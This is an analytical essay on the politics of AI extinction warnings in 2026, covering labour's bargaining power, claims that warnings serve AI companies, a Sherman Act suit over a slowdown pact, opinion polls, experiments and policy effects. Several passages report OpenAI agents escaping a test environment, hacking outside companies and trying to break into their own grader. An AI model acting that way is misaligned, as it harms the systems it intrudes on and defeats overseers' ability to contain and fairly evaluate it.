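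Signers committed only to "the spirit" of the principles. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added that the provisions on liability and competition still needed work. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted to prevent AI monopolies and spread the benefits, and the same share agreed with prohibiting superintelligence for now. The poll contrasted a society that protects children and keeps people in charge with one that avoids "heavy rules", and mentioned no drawbacks of the first. It therefore shows that voters like the principles, but not which ones they would still support if they had to accept drawbacks.

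### Control of AI and control of work

Campaigners against superintelligence can reply to anyone who would rather discuss wages that a union's agreement with an employer works only if the employer can make his machines follow it. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion*, a study for the Future of Life Institute, that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, owning such a system would be worth little, and a union could win a half share of the company and still get nothing.

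A second version of the reply applies even if AI remains obedient. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues observe that companies and governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI that does all the work would remove this reason. If a factory needed no workers, a strike would cost its owner nothing. This argument is harder for the labour movement to dismiss than Aguirre's, because it starts from the unions' own view that workers' power comes from their ability to withhold their labour. Two of Kulveit's co-authors, Deger Turan and David Krueger, endorsed the Pro-Human declaration.

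The critics answer that "keeping control of AI" leaves open who keeps it. If a few companies solve the technical problem before society discusses how to distribute wealth, those companies will have all the bargaining power. The critics therefore want workers to gain influence while employers still need them. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) calls for organising and funding worker groups so that they can take part in the key decisions. Peter Finn of the Teamsters expressed Acemoğlu and Johnson's thesis when he told Bomey that people "get to decide how we want to develop and implement this technology".

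The critics' answer and Kulveit's argument support each other on timing. If workers will lose their leverage once AI can replace them, they should use it now, and slower development would give them more time to use it. Some workplace rules would also help keep AI under control, because a hospital that must let nurses overrule its software will keep people who know how to do so.

But bargaining over the use of AI would not have prevented the incident of July 2026, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, before any employer had bought them. The only workers who could have objected were OpenAI's own, and Coxon asked employees like them to rethink their work. Researchers at the frontier AI companies are expensive and hard to replace, so their refusal to work would hurt their employers more than almost any other strike. They too would lose this leverage if the companies succeed in automating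 AI research.

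## Whether extinction warnings serve the AI companies

Some critics suspect that AI companies profit from warnings about AI. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on an industry's hype and adds to it.

Journalists argued early on that extinction warnings serve the AI companies. In March 2023 Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that the start-ups selling AI wanted people to be afraid of it. On 30 May, the day of the 22-word statement, Natasha Lomas wrote in *TechCrunch* that AI companies had commercial reasons to steer lawmakers towards a distant doomsday and away from questions of competition. Other writers repeated the charge after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Richard Seymour made it in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in *Jacobin*. Serazio (2026) made it in the business magazine *Fortune*, in *AI might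 "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, and the science writer Philip Ball made it in two British magazines.

These critics combine four charges, each of which predicts something different:

| Charge | How the company gains | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Customers assume that so dangerous a product must be powerful | People with AI to sell do most of the warning, and fear helps sales |
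| Investment | Investors want a share of the most important technology in history | Warnings help companies to raise money |
| Regulatory capture | New rules cost small rivals more than they can afford | Companies that warn also support such rules |
| Shifted blame | The public blames a future machine for what a company does now | Officials neglect the company's present conduct |

### Advertising and investment

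Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". The joke equates power with reliability. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 were very capable, but their escape was a good reason for a bank not to give such agents its passwords.

Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. He found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and describes advertisements that encourage people to let AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. Companies seem to prefer making AI look harmless in their advertising.

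Many of the people who warn have no AI to sell. Turing and Wiener had none, and most signers of the 2023 extinction statement were academics. Some people who do sell AI, such as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, complain about the talk of doom, although Meta would also benefit if such talk were good advertising. Serazio can answer that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so a professor may promote AI without meaning to. That answer makes the charge a claim about the warnings' effects, and he doesn't offer the evidence about customers needed to confirm it.

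The investment charge has better historical support. Seymour cites *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao, which documents how Elon Musk and other early backers of OpenAI stressed the danger of extinction. They founded the organisation in 2015 partly because Google had bought DeepMind and they did not trust Google with AI. In Seymour's account, the risk becomes a reason to build AI, because worse people will build it if conscientious people don't. Fear therefore helped raise money for OpenAI, although its first donors gave to a nonprofit that promised them no return.

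By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering public share offerings that Serazio expected to be worth a trillion dollars. Employees who held shares would gain from a high price. Drake Thomas offered to give up all of his shares for a better chance of survival, but the offer cost him nothing because nobody could accept it. Coxon lost money by leaving Anthropic when he did, which is better evidence against a financial motive.

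Share prices are a poor test of whether extinction warnings serve the AI companies. On 5 November, after eight weeks of unusually loud warnings, the Nasdaq Composite index fell by 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). The fall would be surprising if talk of extinction reliably attracted investors, but Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) attributed it to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. The warnings may have had little effect on prices either way.

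### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulation can help a large company by burdening its smaller competitors more. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion loses 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million loses 20% and may have to close. The large company could then gain more from the start-up's closure than it spends on obeying the law.

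Andrew Ng said in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On 15 September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He did not name Anthropic, and he emphasised that this was his personal opinion.

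Two Californian bills allow a comparison between what the companies said about extinction and what they asked of legislators:

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety plans, audits, the ability to shut a model down, liability for catastrophic harm | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| Developers covered | Those whose models cost more than $100 million to train | Mainly those with annual revenue above $500 million |
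| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| Outcome | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it | In force since January 2026 |

Both bills exempted the start-up in the example. Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Opponents argued that the bill could still hurt small companies indirectly. Many start-ups build their products on models that Meta and others give away, and liability might have made those companies stop. The start-ups would then have had to buy from companies such as OpenAI. This gave OpenAI a good reason to support SB 1047 if it wanted regulatory capture, but it opposed the bill.

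OpenAI's record better fits another suspicion, that a company can earn goodwill by asking for regulation in general while opposing specific bills. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to the Senate that a new agency license the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California and that such rules should come from the federal government, which had passed none. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, but readers could not have told from his signature on the extinction statement which laws he would support.

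Anthropic's warnings and its lobbying are more consistent. But it had already published a safety framework before SB 53 required one, so the law added little to what it was already doing and obliged its large rivals to do the same. In June 2026 Amodei announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, with a promise of "substantial financial backing". A company could spend money on a law because it believes its own warnings or because it expects to profit from the law.

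The blogger saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, answers the charge by pointing out that Dario Amodei asked for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and still asks for it now that Anthropic leads. This consistency counts against the idea that he invented the danger to protect a lead, but it is not conclusive, because a company that is behind can also gain from rules that slow the leader down.

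The content of the proposed rules helps show whether the warnings serve the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. A speed limit on automated AI research would bind only companies able to automate it, so it would hardly affect a start-up with a customer-service chatbot. But it could preserve the ranking among the leading companies, which is the danger that antitrust law addresses.

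### The waiver and the lawsuit

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This explains why companies might agree to one, but such an agreement also resembles a cartel, whose members all produce less so that none loses customers to the others. A joint slowdown could save the companies money, because each could delay spending on its next model while subscribers kept paying for the current one.

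Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. Amodei was therefore describing a real legal problem when he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

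Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on 12 September, the day he published them. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

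On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They seek to represent all paying subscribers in the United States and want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they also cite *Pacing the Frontier*, the July staff statement, as an early sign of coordination.

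The plaintiffs don't object if a company decides on its own to slow down. Nor do they object if companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to a private agreement, and will have to prove that one exists. Four executives who praise the same idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything. Lehane's confirmation is better evidence because it concerns actual joint work, but its value depends on what that work was. The plaintiffs have a much stronger case if the companies agreed when to train or release their next models than if they only exchanged methods for containing agents, which would not have harmed subscribers.

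The subscribers do not allege in their lawsuit that the companies' fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern its safety. The subscribers could win or lose whether or not the executives are sincere, so a verdict would not settle whether the warnings are marketing.

The request for a waiver has not helped the companies' reputation in Washington. Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", and his administration described the companies' bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. According to the same report, the companies asked Congress and regulators for a "broad" exemption, though Amodei had called for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Some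 senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could let companies share news of accidents, which is of little use to a cartel, and still forbid them to agree on release dates.

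### Blaming the machine

Critics such as Timnit Gebru had argued since 2023 that talk of powerful machines draws attention away from the people who build them. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, applies this argument to reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" in the July incident. Ball cites Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that someone had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. She said, "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place."

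Ball adds that the staff could have switched the model off at any time "had they been paying attention". His criticism of OpenAI is fair, but it doesn't show that loss of control is a fantasy. Wiener had worried about exactly this situation, in which staff have an off switch but aren't paying attention.

Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as the failure of one company. This spreads the blame from OpenAI to the whole industry, as the critics would expect. But he also disclosed that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, which he might have left out if he were trying to protect his own company.

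If the warnings were meant to distract officials from the companies' present conduct, they failed with at least one agency. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The inquiry began in the summer, before Coxon resigned, so his warning did not cause it, and it continued through two months of headlines about extinction.

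### Motive and truth

The critics of autumn 2026 mostly accept that the people giving the warnings are sincere. Neither Seymour nor Ball doubts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith. Ball objects instead, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists assume its employees must know best. Sincere people can still be wrong, as Bill Joy was about self-copying nanomachines. A company's financial interest in a warning does not make the warning false either, since smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of a real danger.

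A motive to warn can make a warning almost worthless as evidence, but it gives the reader no reason to think the danger less likely than before. In a hypothetical example, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. An independent scientist would warn the public with a probability of 80% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. Her warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the reader's estimate to about 31%. A chief executive who profits from fear would warn with a probability of 95% if the danger were real and 90% if it were not, so his warning should raise the estimate only to about 10.5%. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from executives and investors who would lose money if governments restricted AI.

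Seymour therefore needs a second argument, about the technology itself. He writes that a language model no more has goals than a thermostat does, and that people who fear superintelligence mistake a description of its behaviour for the cause. The objection is relevant, but the July agents are evidence against it. According to Amodei, they tried to break into the program that was grading them, a step towards a high score that nobody had asked them to take. The effect on the companies they hacked was the same whether or not they "really" wanted the score.

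A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its statements. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and he revealed a training delay at the end of November. A delay weakens the charge that extinction warnings serve the company to the extent that Anthropic lost customers over it and did not need it anyway, for example to fix a fault. OpenAI paused training from 20 September to 1 October after a research model had gained limited internet access, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI had an accident to deal with.

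Internal documents would be even more informative. Coxon wrote that many executives express more fear in private than to the press. If the warnings were meant to advertise the products or attract investment, one would expect executives to express less fear in private. The subscribers' complaint contains no internal documents, but if the court lets the case proceed, their lawyers can demand the companies' emails. Emails showing that executives planned a warning to impress investors would strongly support the critics. If the emails instead showed executives confiding fears that they had toned down in public, Coxon would be right about those executives, but this wouldn't show that their fears were justified.

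## Measured effects on the public and on policy

Researchers can measure some effects of the warnings. Critics expect that people who hear about extinction will worry less about the harm AI already does.

### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and divided them into four groups. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five stories about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they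 would all have the same tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the ratings. "Significant" means the effect passed the 5% threshold after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1, February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2, May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3, June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
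|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's alarm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in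 advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass a 5% threshold by chance even if no headline had any effect.

In every group, participants also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a reader's concern is a fixed quantity, but much weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but an editor has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings. The control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines did not displace any others, whereas in a newspaper they would. Participants also read five headlines once, rather than months of coverage. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes made the suitably modest claim that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically"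 come at the expense of present problems.

Studies of press coverage could test the claim about newspapers more directly. Hoes and Gilardi cite one, an analysis by Roe and Perkins of British headlines from 2023, as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. To show that these stories displace others, researchers would also have to show that stories about bias or labour became rarer when stories about extinction became more common. The warnings did prompt critics to publish. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* responded in 2023 with an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and that *The Washington Post* ran a similarly dismissive article a week later.

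### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people spent an hour at Harvard listening to Nate Soares, who wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. By comparison, Hoes and Gilardi's participants read headlines for a few minutes. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards.

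In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report asking the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, while the mean rose by only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

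People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine of the 15 raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The event also increased the share of people who strongly agreed with the 22-word extinction statement of 2023 from 73% to 85%.

This audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed at least somewhat with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although they answered anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they left early because they were unimpressed, the matched sample overstates the effect. The study had no control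 group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. It supports only the conclusion that an hour of argument can raise the estimates of newcomers who want to hear it.

### The poll behind the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its 2025 call for a prohibition. Its pollster questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the descriptions they were shown. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and could outmanoeuvre human organisations. They also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expect "enormous benefits" while critics fear "extreme risks". The description is reasonably balanced,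 but the answers show what Americans think after a short briefing rather than their views beforehand.

The 64% of Americans who opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable include the 30% of Americans who thought nobody should ever develop it. So only about a third took the position in the institute's statement, which allows for lifting the prohibition one day.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) counts as supporters of the status quo only the 5% of respondents who wanted developers to build superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". But another answer, that companies should develop it through normal business processes, describes American practice in 2025 at least as well. Bryson Gillette put the supporters of these two answers together at 16%, which is still a small minority but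 about three times the number the institute publicised.

The institute also emphasised that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. But the correct answers on the quiz included that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so the quiz partly measured whether respondents already considered AI dangerous. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development.

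Respondents rated each policy separately, so one person could support both "slow, heavily regulated" development (73%) and an "immediate pause" until developers prove that AI is safe (64%). Pollsters who make people choose one option find less support for stopping. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A poll that month for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

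### Opinion before and after Coxon's resignation

The polls of September 2026 appeared within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on the 8th. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Earlier polls asked about the same danger in different words. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes one for Yahoo News, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes one for the magazine *The Argument*.

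| Date | Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yahoo News | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | *The Argument* | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | Politico | At least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

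Question wording more likely explains most of the difference between the polls in the table than a real trend, in which fear would have halved over the winter and more than doubled over the summer. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can call that chance moderate and be very concerned about it, but would not call extinction likely. *The Argument* also surveyed only registered voters.

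Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac calls "little changed" since March. Other pollsters asked about the pace of AI. In January, 59% told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May the figure in an Economist/YouGov poll was 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives 64% for a poll of 2,140 people by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September. These three pollsters used different methods, so their figures cannot establish a trend, but they do not suggest that Coxon's posts made the public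 much more impatient with the pace of AI.

Fear of extinction in particular may have grown more. In November 2023, 43% of Americans told YouGov (2023) that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. By March 2025 the figure was 37%, so the 2023 statements had not started a steady rise. YouGov's later *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Liberals and conservatives could read the same warnings, so the warnings alone do not explain the difference. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China will gain an advantage. His supporters and opponents may have adjusted their views accordingly.

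Americans were also wary of AI before any of the famous statements. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* reports a Monmouth University poll, taken shortly before the pause letter, in which 55% thought AI could eventually pose an existential threat, up from 44% in 2015. In a YouGov (2026) survey completed on 2 April 2026, before the summer's incidents and resignations, 75% wanted more regulation of AI.

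Jain found that only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Their study and Jain's poll predate Coxon's resignation, which may have changed how much people care about AI.

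These polls offer little support for the distraction claim. In the poll that Labow describes, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that worry about AI has grown over the years. In the same survey, as reported in TechSpot's *Pew survey*, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% two years earlier. Fear of job losses therefore grew while the warnings about extinction became louder, though a poll cannot show whether it would have grown faster without them.

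The public has not accepted the companies' picture of the danger either. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Many Americans apparently distrust the leaders of AI companies but still believe their warnings of extinction. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in these leaders, but Landymore reports that only 26% thought the warnings were a marketing stunt.

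### From statements to policy

Governments and companies have also acted since 2023, and campaigners often claim credit. A link between a statement and a later action is documented if the people responsible acknowledged it or carried out what the statement promised. It is plausible if the timing and content fit but other causes could explain the action equally well. It is unsupported if there is no evidence for it or the evidence points to another cause.

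| Statement | Later event | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of spring 2023 | Biden and Sunak speak publicly about extreme risks | Documented |
| Warnings of spring 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Plausible |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Slower training of large models | Unsupported |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Any national prohibition | Unsupported |
| Warnings of 2023–2025 | State laws on frontier AI | Plausible |
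| *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon, 2026 | OpenAI's pauses in training | Unsupported |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Documented |
| Warnings of 2026 | Talks between the United States and China | Plausible |
| Warnings of 2026 | Results of the midterm elections | Unsupported |

Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak cited the warnings of AI's pioneers in June 2023. Sunak announced a world summit in Britain about a week after the extinction statement. But he had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, before the statement appeared. All three men also signed it, so its effect is hard to separate from that of their access to him. The release of GPT-4 in March and Sunak's own reasons for wanting to host a summit may also have contributed.

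The warnings did not permanently set British priorities. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee judged catastrophic risks less likely than near-term ones, though not impossible. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises the committee's view that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

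No leading company followed the pause letter, and no country had prohibited superintelligence by early December 2026. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported its superintelligence statement and California's new safety law, SB 53, in the same newsletter. The statement cannot have caused the law, because Governor Newsom had signed the law more than three weeks earlier, on 29 September.

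The other state laws also came too early for the most recent warnings to have caused them. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor of Illinois signed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large developers in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Coxon resigned that September. The earlier warnings are more likely to have influenced these laws, because the pause letter had asked for auditing and oversight of the most capable systems. Lobbying probably mattered more than signatures, though. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and legislators reused parts of it in SB 53.

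OpenAI's pauses in training are the clearest case of incidents prompting action that letters had failed to prompt. The first pause followed the July break-ins, which Sam Altman called the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios. The September pause began 12 days after Coxon's resignation, but OpenAI attributed it to a research model's unplanned access to the internet. Years of warnings may have made the company's managers quicker to stop, though nobody there has said so.

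Anthropic let in outside evaluators, as Dario Amodei had promised in his September essay. The link is easy to trace because he runs the company, so the essay is more an example of a chief executive announcing a decision than of a warning persuading someone.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). After another meeting in November, Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* had asked Washington to support international work of roughly this kind. But Trump had called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy",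 so the letter is unlikely to have persuaded him. The incident channel is a more direct response to the July breach than to any statement, and the two countries had already agreed in 2024 to keep people in control of nuclear launches.

Several politicians responded to the alarm of September. On the 16th Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said that "we need to pump the brakes" until there are rules, and asked for mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). His party won both houses of Congress in November, but candidates talked mainly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*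 (November 2026). A possible reason is that neither party was much more trusted than the other on AI. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Transformer expects strong AI legislation to have a much better chance in the new Congress, and campaign groups concerned with safety did well, so the warnings may still affect federal law.

### Statements, incidents and new capabilities

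Warnings about AI tend to appear just after something alarming has happened, so both may get credit for the same response. In 2026 the sequence was as follows:

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased model Claude Mythos can find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly twenty years | New capability |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a global pause mechanism and discloses that Claude writes most of its code | Statement and new capability |
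| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-ins by its agents | Incident |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Statement |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Statement |

One way to separate the effects of warnings from those of incidents is to compare cases in which only one was present. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 came closest to a warning without a fresh incident. It gathered tens of thousands of signatures within days, but no government adopted its demand. The disclosure about Claude Mythos in April 2026 came without a mass letter, and Axios reports that it pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. This comparison suggests that officials respond more to a demonstration than to a mass letter. However, these are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. The 2025 statement demanded a prohibition, while the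 administration could respond to Mythos with much less.

Statements may also work by changing how people interpret a later incident. Without a decade of warnings about loss of control, officials might have treated the July break-ins as ordinary hacking. If so, the response required both the warnings and the break-ins, and cannot be attributed to either alone.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would at least show when opinion changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 Americans in February–March and again in June–July. The second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, so it provides a baseline from before the alarm. But the disclosure, the employees' statement and Coxon's resignation all followed within seven weeks. A single round of interviews in the autumn could therefore measure only their combined effect.
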